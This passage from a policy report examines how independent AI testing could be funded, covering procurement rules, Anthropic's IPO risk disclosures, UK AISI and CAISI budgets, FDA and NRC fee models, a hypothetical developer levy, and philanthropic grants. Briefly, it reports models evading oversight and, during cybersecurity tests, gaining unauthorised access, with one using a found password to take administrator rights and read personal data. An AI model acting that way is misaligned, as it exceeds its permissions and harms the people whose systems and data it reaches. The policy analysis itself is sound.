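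Canada's right to test is useful because suppliers can't refuse by citing trade secrecy. But the right leads to no spending on testing until someone uses it. To fund independent assurance, the government also has to set aside money for testers or require suppliers to provide a report from an approved tester.

Customers can also use their buying power against a supplier's safety limits. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the War Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has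 asked the full court to rehear the case.

This dispute was about what the government could do with the models, not whether Anthropic had tested them. Still, other suppliers may conclude that they can lose a very large customer by restricting how their models are used. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or choose other suppliers.

### Purchasing rules in cybersecurity and construction

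No study seems to have compared AI suppliers' conduct before and after these rules. The longer record in cybersecurity shows that a government may gain little by accepting a supplier's word.

From the end of 2017, the Pentagon required contractors that handled sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements, but mostly let them assess themselves. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant hired by MORSECORP told the company that its score was actually −142. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had defrauded the government.

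One company's case doesn't show how common this was, but the Pentagon's inspector general also found in 2019 that contractors weren't consistently applying the required protections. The Pentagon has since created a certification scheme, under which many contracts are scheduled to start requiring a certificate from an outside assessor in November 2026. The Pentagon estimated that the assessments and yearly declarations would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years. This purchasing rule creates steady paid work for assessors, but it is too recent to know whether contractors suffer fewer breaches.

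Britain has required a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some central government contracts since 2014. The government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to apply, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the certificate. The figure also doesn't measure how many companies got certified because government contracts required it.

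Better evidence of that kind comes from construction. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet environmental standards. Private developers in those cities then used LEED, a certificate for green buildings, more than developers in similar cities without such a rule. More local professionals also gained LEED qualifications.

The cities' purchases had apparently helped build expertise that private customers could use. AI assurance is short of expertise too, and a government that paid for regular independent tests could help train people who would later work for banks and retailers. But AI testers would have to keep relearning their trade, whereas builders could learn a stable standard and use it for years.

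### What Anthropic told investors

In the United States, a company selling shares to the public must describe the risks that are material, or important, to investors. It can face lawsuits if its registration statement is misleading, and describing a past event as a future possibility can be misleading. In 2021 the education company Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had, among other things, described a known data breach as hypothetical.

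Companies are not required to discuss a separate list of AI risks. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee complained that companies' AI disclosures were inconsistent. It proposed that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report important uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the proposal on the day of the vote because existing rules already cover AI when it is material, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* expected no new guidance soon.

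Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 shows how much risk disclosure the general rules can produce. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models are getting better at evading oversight. It also concedes that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

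Anthropic disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

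Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's IPO filing is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to anyone but investors, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public.

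Chakravorti's objection points to a limit in securities law itself. If an accident would cost society $1 billion and the developer would bear 10% of it, the law applies only to the developer's $100 million. That amount might not be material for a company with $131 billion on hand.

Outside accountants must audit the financial statements in a filing like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but nobody independent has to verify its safety claims, such as its account of how well the company controls its models. The cover states that the SEC hasn't judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Stock market listings therefore create hardly any work for AI auditors. The banks that sell the shares could change this without a new law by commissioning their own checks of the safety claims. They have a reason to do so, because they can be liable for misleading statements.

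Shareholders may have little direct influence after Anthropic's listing. A special share gives the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. This could protect safety spending from investors who want higher profits, but investors who want more independent testing also couldn't outvote the founders. They could only sell their shares or offer less when buying.

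### Whether share prices react to AI incidents

Share prices sometimes fall sharply after an AI system fails in public. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. A year later, its shares fell by more than 4% on a Monday, after a weekend of criticism of its Gemini image generator, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people.

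Investors probably saw both mistakes as signs that Google might be losing a commercial race, rather than as signs of danger. Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before the first fall. Releasing a better model sooner, with less testing, would have given these investors what they wanted.

Investors' reactions to accidents that hurt people are also hard to isolate. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. General Motors withdrew its profit forecast the same day because of a strike, so we can't infer from that day's share price what investors thought of the accident. And when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, neither developer had publicly traded shares.

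Even a tiny fall in a developer's share price could justify safety spending if it lasted. In the example of the $5 million safety investment, the spending pays for itself only if the developer bears another 15% of a $1 billion loss, or $150 million. That is 0.15% of the value of a developer worth $100 billion. Researchers would struggle to detect so small an effect in a share price that often moves by 2% in a day, so a lack of visible reactions wouldn't prove that investors are indifferent.

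Anthropic's listing should provide better evidence, because its shares will have a daily price and its business is almost entirely AI. The useful comparison will be between how the share price responds to incidents that threaten Anthropic's sales and how it responds to incidents, like the false police tip, that mostly affect other people.

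## Government budgets, developer fees and grants

If customers and investors won't pay for independent tests of AI, the money has to come from taxpayers, from developers who are legally required to pay, or from donors. These sources differ in how much they provide, how reliable they are, and how much influence they give developers over the work.

| Source | Rough size | How steady it is | Who can cut it off |
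|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | Ministers set budgets for several years at a time | Ministers |
| America's testing centre (CAISI) | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Congress decides every year | Congress |
| Compulsory fees on developers | As much as the law allows | They recur until the law expires | Congress |
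| Philanthropic grants | At least tens of millions of dollars a year | Most grants last a few years | The donor |
| Company funds and pledges | About $10 million in one fund, billions in promises | It depends on the company | The company |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government funded a taskforce with an initial £100 million in April 2023. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff.

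The government's June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four, so this comes to £60 million to £80 million a year, roughly what AISI already had.

The extra £120 million came after the summer's AI incidents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced it on 24 October, for testing, research and technical standards, but attached no period to the sum. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, lists £23 million over three years for another body, the AI Economics Institute, but also gives no period for AISI's money. The period makes a big difference:

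| If AISI spends the £120 million over | Extra per year | Yearly budget, if the rest stays at £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £186 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £96 million |

So the institute's budget could nearly triple for one year or rise by less than half for four years. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next spending review for 2027. If that review builds the increase into AISI's normal budget, that will be good evidence of sustained funding.

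The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to rogue AI agents (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The new unit will presumably compete with AISI for many of the same specialists.

AISI is funded by taxes, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it still relies on them for access to their models, which it has no legal power to demand before release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. AISI also depends on political support. Computer Weekly reports that the government is moving it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which could give its findings more influence but could also make it more vulnerable if a future prime minister is less interested in AI.

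The October package also includes £100 million of government money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a developer less than their face value if it has spare computing power, and a laboratory that builds its work around one company's models will find it harder to switch. The conflict of interest is mild because the laboratory isn't meant to judge those companies, but it would be serious if AISI accepted a similar gift.

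### The American testing centre

CAISI is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The published figures for CAISI's budget seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | What Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026 |
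| $11 million | The starting point in the administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $15 million | The 2026 money plus half of a two-year loan |
| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $20 million a year | The limit in a House bill for 2027 to 2032 |
| $100 million a year | The limit in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew |

The American fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, which houses CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the wording, which gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, so NIST could lawfully have spent less.

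The best guide to what CAISI had available in 2026 is a $15 million figure from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It includes $5 million from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, half of a $10 million loan that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so a third of the total was borrowed and due to run out.

Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, report that the 2027 request would raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million. IFP reports a rise from $11 million to $27 million. Neither explains why the starting point is $1 million above the 2026 maximum. These differences are too small to matter much, since either version of the request would more than double the funding.

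### Authorised money and real money

The last two rows of the table are authorisation amounts, unlike the other rows. Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. An *authorisation* creates a programme and often states how much Congress may later give it. An *appropriation* lets the agency spend. A law authorising $20 million a year for CAISI would provide no money until Congress also appropriated it, and Congress often appropriates less than the authorised amount.

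The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule had blocked larger amounts before anyone formally introduced them, because the House Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling. Both accounts could be true if Obernolte raised the amendment only to make a point.

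The bill would still be useful without more money. CAISI exists because the administration wants it to. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. A law couldn't prevent that kind of interference, but it would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit.

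The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. The bill would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. The administration had asked for a similar cut, although it wanted CAISI, which is part of NIST, to grow. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The two chambers must agree on one bill before it can become law.

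CAISI's final 2027 budget doesn't appear to have been published. When Congress hasn't passed a spending bill by 1 October, it usually funds agencies temporarily at about the previous year's level. An agency that expected its budget to double can't then safely hire everyone it planned to.

### What CAISI would need

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. IFP listed the tasks, spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, and estimated how many staff each task would take. It budgeted about $350,000 a year for most staff members, including overheads, then added money for support staff, contracts and computing power. Developing evaluations and standards was the largest item, at $24.6 million. A minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, which is close to the 2027 request.

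IFP isn't neutral, since it signed a letter organised by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking Congress for more money for NIST and CAISI. But it published its method, so a sceptic can change the assumptions. The weakest assumption may be that a set of evaluations can run for many years before it needs a major update. If the tests had to change every few months, as AIUC's standard does, CAISI would need to keep far more of its engineers on updating them.

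IFP also suggests ways to fund CAISI without going through Congress. NIST could move money from its other work, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. These would help for a year or two, but all the money would depend on officials choosing to renew it. IFP backs a bill to create a NIST foundation that could take donations from companies and philanthropists. A foundation could reasonably pay for fellowships, but it shouldn't let an AI developer pay for the team that tests that developer's models.

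### How drug companies pay for the FDA

A user fee could provide steadier funding than yearly budget votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. Before that, it had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. The companies accepted fees in exchange for faster reviews.

Congress writes a revenue target into law, with adjustments for inflation and workload, and the FDA calculates the fees needed to raise it. A fifth of the target comes from application fees, which were about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application with clinical trial data. The rest comes from yearly fees on drugs already approved. Because the target is set in advance, the FDA doesn't earn more by approving one more drug. It can collect the fees only if Congress also keeps tax funding above a minimum, which stops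 lawmakers from simply replacing tax funding with fees.

The first round of fees paid for about 600 new staff. In 2002 Congress's watchdog, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Health Affairs* that the number of reviewers mattered more for approval times than whether fees or taxes paid for them. This suggests that a regulator can work faster with more money from any source, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a bigger CAISI.

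The evidence on safety is mixed. The same watchdog report found that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons 3.5% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. The FDA withdrew so few drugs that the difference could easily be due to chance. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

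The deadlines that came with the fees look more worrying. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards, including withdrawals and severe warnings. The deadlines may not have caused all of the extra problems, because reviewers may have left the hardest cases until last. Even so, if developers paid for CAISI's tests, CAISI would be unwise to promise them a result by a fixed date.

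The fees have also given drug companies a regular chance to bargain over how the FDA works, because the fee law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before Congress renews it. Aaron Mitchell, Niti Trivedi and Peter Bach (2022) reviewed the successive laws and found that the laws had lowered some standards of evidence and given companies more involvement in FDA decisions. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Companies had paid the fees to get drugs onto the market sooner, and such monitoring didn't help with that.

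AI developers would have even less reason to pay for monitoring after release. They don't need CAISI's approval to sell a model, so a faster CAISI is worth little to them. A fee law for AI would probably have to pass despite their objections, or offer them something else they want, such as protection from state laws.

### How nuclear plants pay for the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress has excluded. In practice this is roughly 85% of the total. It charges in two ways:

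- **Hourly fees** cover work for a particular company, such as reviewing a reactor design. The standard rate is a little over $300, so a review that takes 50,000 hours costs more than $15 million.
- **Annual fees** cover the rest, including research and rule-writing. Each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year.

Congress decides how much the NRC can spend, and the fees that industry pays the commission reimburse the Treasury. Billing more hours therefore doesn't increase the commission's budget. But the fees give it little protection from a hostile Congress, which could cut its budget and the industry's bills together.

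The NRC's staff numbers rose and fell despite its fee funding. The agency expanded in the 2000s for an expected wave of new reactors, most of which were never built, and then shrank by more than a quarter between 2010 and the early 2020s. As plants closed, the remaining reactors had to cover a larger share of the common costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee. A fee-funded AI regulator would have the same problem, since it would depend on only a few frontier developers, any of which could merge or fail.

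Hourly billing doesn't reward the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for speed either, because the applicant, not the NRC, pays for the extra hours of a slow review. Congress cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors in 2024. The next year President Trump ordered the NRC to set firm deadlines and cap the hourly fees it could recover. The FDA's experience suggests the NRC should watch closely for rushed decisions.

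No published study seems to have isolated the effect of fee funding on nuclear safety. The best-known case of deference to a plant owner is Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC let the reactor run several weeks past the date by which its staff wanted it inspected. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. This looks like capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But a regulator funded by taxes might have made the same choice, because a shutdown would have cost the owner just as much.

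Banking provides better evidence of the effect of fees. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied American bank regulators funded by fees from the banks they supervise. They used the points where the fee rate changes to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of a bank's size, and found that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid them more. Banks could also switch regulators and pay their fees to the new one instead. A fee on AI developers should therefore be compulsory and collected by a single national body, so that developers can't reduce it by going elsewhere.

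### The fee clause in the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that includes a fee of this kind. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's director could also charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers and to the auditors that CAISI would license. The revenue threshold for developers would be $500 million, the same as in New York's Act.

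The fees couldn't exceed CAISI's costs. They would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation". This is much stronger protection than the NRC has, because the money would keep coming even if Congress failed to pass a budget. CAISI would have to set the fees through public rule-making, which would make a private deal with one developer harder.

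The clause has two weaknesses. It allows the director to charge fees but doesn't require them, so a director who wanted to please the industry could charge nothing. And the section on CAISI, including the fees, would expire three years after the bill became law, so developers could bargain over its renewal even sooner than drug companies do.

Transformer reports that the draft also overrode too many state laws for most Democrats, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

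### What a small levy would raise

Suppose the government charged frontier developers 0.2% of their yearly AI revenue above $500 million. These three developers and their revenues are invented:

| Developer | AI revenue | Revenue above $500 million | Levy at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $39.5 billion | $79 million |
| B | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $19 million |
| C | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 million |
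| Total | $51 billion | $49.5 billion | $99 million |

This would raise more than six times what CAISI had in 2026, and more than either IFP's $84 million estimate or AISI's regular budget of about $89 million. A rate of 0.03% would be enough to raise CAISI's current $15 million. If developers passed the whole 0.2% on to customers, the online retailer that spends $200,000 a year on the model behind its refund agent would pay an extra $400 a year.

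So a tiny levy could pay for a much larger testing centre. Designing the levy is harder, because the amount it raises would fall with developers' revenue. If developer A's revenue halved to $20 billion, the total would drop from $99 million to $59 million, and the centre would have to lay off testers when developers might be cutting their own safety staff.

The government could instead fix the centre's budget at $100 million and divide the bill according to revenue above the threshold. The centre's income would then be stable, but when A's revenue halved, B's bill would rise from about $19 million to $32 million through no action of its own. The centre could soften both problems with a reserve fund, saving part of the levy in good years to spend in bad ones.

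The government would also have to decide which revenue counts. Alphabet's total revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. At 0.2% of total revenue, Alphabet would pay about $800 million a year, far more than a developer that sells only AI would pay. Counting only AI revenue is fairer, but a company that puts AI into its search engine has wide discretion over how much of its advertising revenue to classify as AI revenue.

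A levy on sales, like a flat fee for a state backstop, raises money without making developers more careful. Charging developers extra when their models need repeated tests could encourage more care, as long as someone other than the testing centre decided when to repeat them. Otherwise the centre would have a financial reason to find faults.

Developer A would pay 80% of the bill in this example. If its staff began to see the company as the centre's main customer, the centre's staff might do the same. The safest arrangement is for the tax authority to collect the money under a fixed formula, so that testers never invoice a developer or ask it for a favour. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when they were similarly separated from the firms they audited.

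### Grants and company pledges

Grants are much quicker to arrange than laws. A donor can fund an unpopular line of research next month, without persuading a committee. But large announcements can be misleading, because the money promised may not yet have been awarded or paid. A grant-maker may pay an award in instalments over several years, and some promises have no timetable.

| Source | What it promised | What is known about awards or payments |
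|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", announced in October 2025 without an end date | $40.5 million in awards to 208 community nonprofits in December 2025, from a separate fund |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million, announced in 2023 | About $5 million for 11 projects, announced in December 2025, after smaller earlier rounds |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million in a 2025 call for technical safety research | It lists its grants publicly, one by one |
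| OpenAI's computing pledge | 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, over four years | *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never got close to this |

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and AI but didn't say how it would divide the money between them. The promise is more than 250 times AISI's regular yearly budget. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion across several causes over the following year. Even a tenth of that $1 billion would pay for a CAISI of the size IFP wants. Until the foundation publishes how much it has paid to AI safety projects, the $25 billion can't be counted as safety funding.

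Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its $10 million fund is very small given that the contributors include several of the world's richest companies as well as philanthropists. The money would pay for perhaps two years of the most demanding audits of a single developer.

Pledges to spend a fixed share of a research budget on safety, such as the third that Bengio and colleagues proposed, could provide much more, but outsiders can rarely check them. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI repeatedly turned down its alignment team's requests for computing power, and it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year pledge. A pledge would be more credible if an auditor reported each year how much computing power safety teams had requested and received. The company would also have to define safety work in advance, because otherwise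 it could meet its target by relabelling existing work on preventing chatbot mistakes as safety work.

### When the donor has a stake

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. A researcher who hopes for another grant may well wonder how Coefficient Giving would react to a harsh report on Anthropic, though these ties don't show that it has favoured the company.

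When one donor funds much of a field, the field can also look more independent than it is. Transformer, which argues for a stronger CAISI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. If a think tank, a journalist and an evaluator share a funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separately funded groups. Disclosure lets readers notice the shared funding.

OpenAI's foundation has a more direct conflict, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A critical evaluation that lowered the company's value would reduce what the foundation could give away. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and some of that may go to AI safety. Their donations could greatly increase the field's funding within a few years, but they could also make more of that funding depend on the share price of a company the field needs to examine.

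Pooling money from several funders can make researchers less dependent on any one company than if a company such as OpenAI paid them directly. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists its backers, who include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026.

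A pool also needs rules on conflicts of interest. The project's advisers, named in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), include a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who is listed as a Carnegie Mellon professor but also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Such advisers know the subject well, and advising isn't the same as choosing who gets a grant. But they should stay out of decisions about projects that could embarrass their own companies, and the fund should publish when they do.

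These protections are probably sufficient for basic research, because other scientists can check the results. Evaluations that depend on confidential access to a model are harder to check, so the model's developer shouldn't fund them, even through a pool, unless the developer has no power over who does the work or whether the results are published.

### Total safety spending

Nobody publishes complete accounts of AI safety spending, partly because developers rarely separate it from the rest of their research. A rough estimate can start from the number of people working in the field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the number of full-time staff at each organisation working on AI safety, including teams inside AI companies. The total is about 1,100, of whom about 600 do technical work.

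At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, 1,100 people would cost $385 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly for data centres and equipment. On these figures, global spending on AI safety staff was about one-thousandth of the four companies' capital investment.

The safety figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Staff at AI companies often earn far more than $350,000, nonprofit staff often earn less, and the estimate leaves out the computing power that safety teams use. The capital figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Even if true safety spending were five times higher, it would still be under half a percent of the four companies' capital investment.

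The definition of safety work matters more than any of these errors. The British government counted 12,572 people working in AI assurance in Britain alone, more than eleven times McAleese's figure for the whole world. Its count included people who check that a hiring tool is fair or a chatbot is accurate, while McAleese mostly counted people who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Under the British definition, a government could fulfill a promise to double "AI safety spending" without funding any more tests of frontier models.
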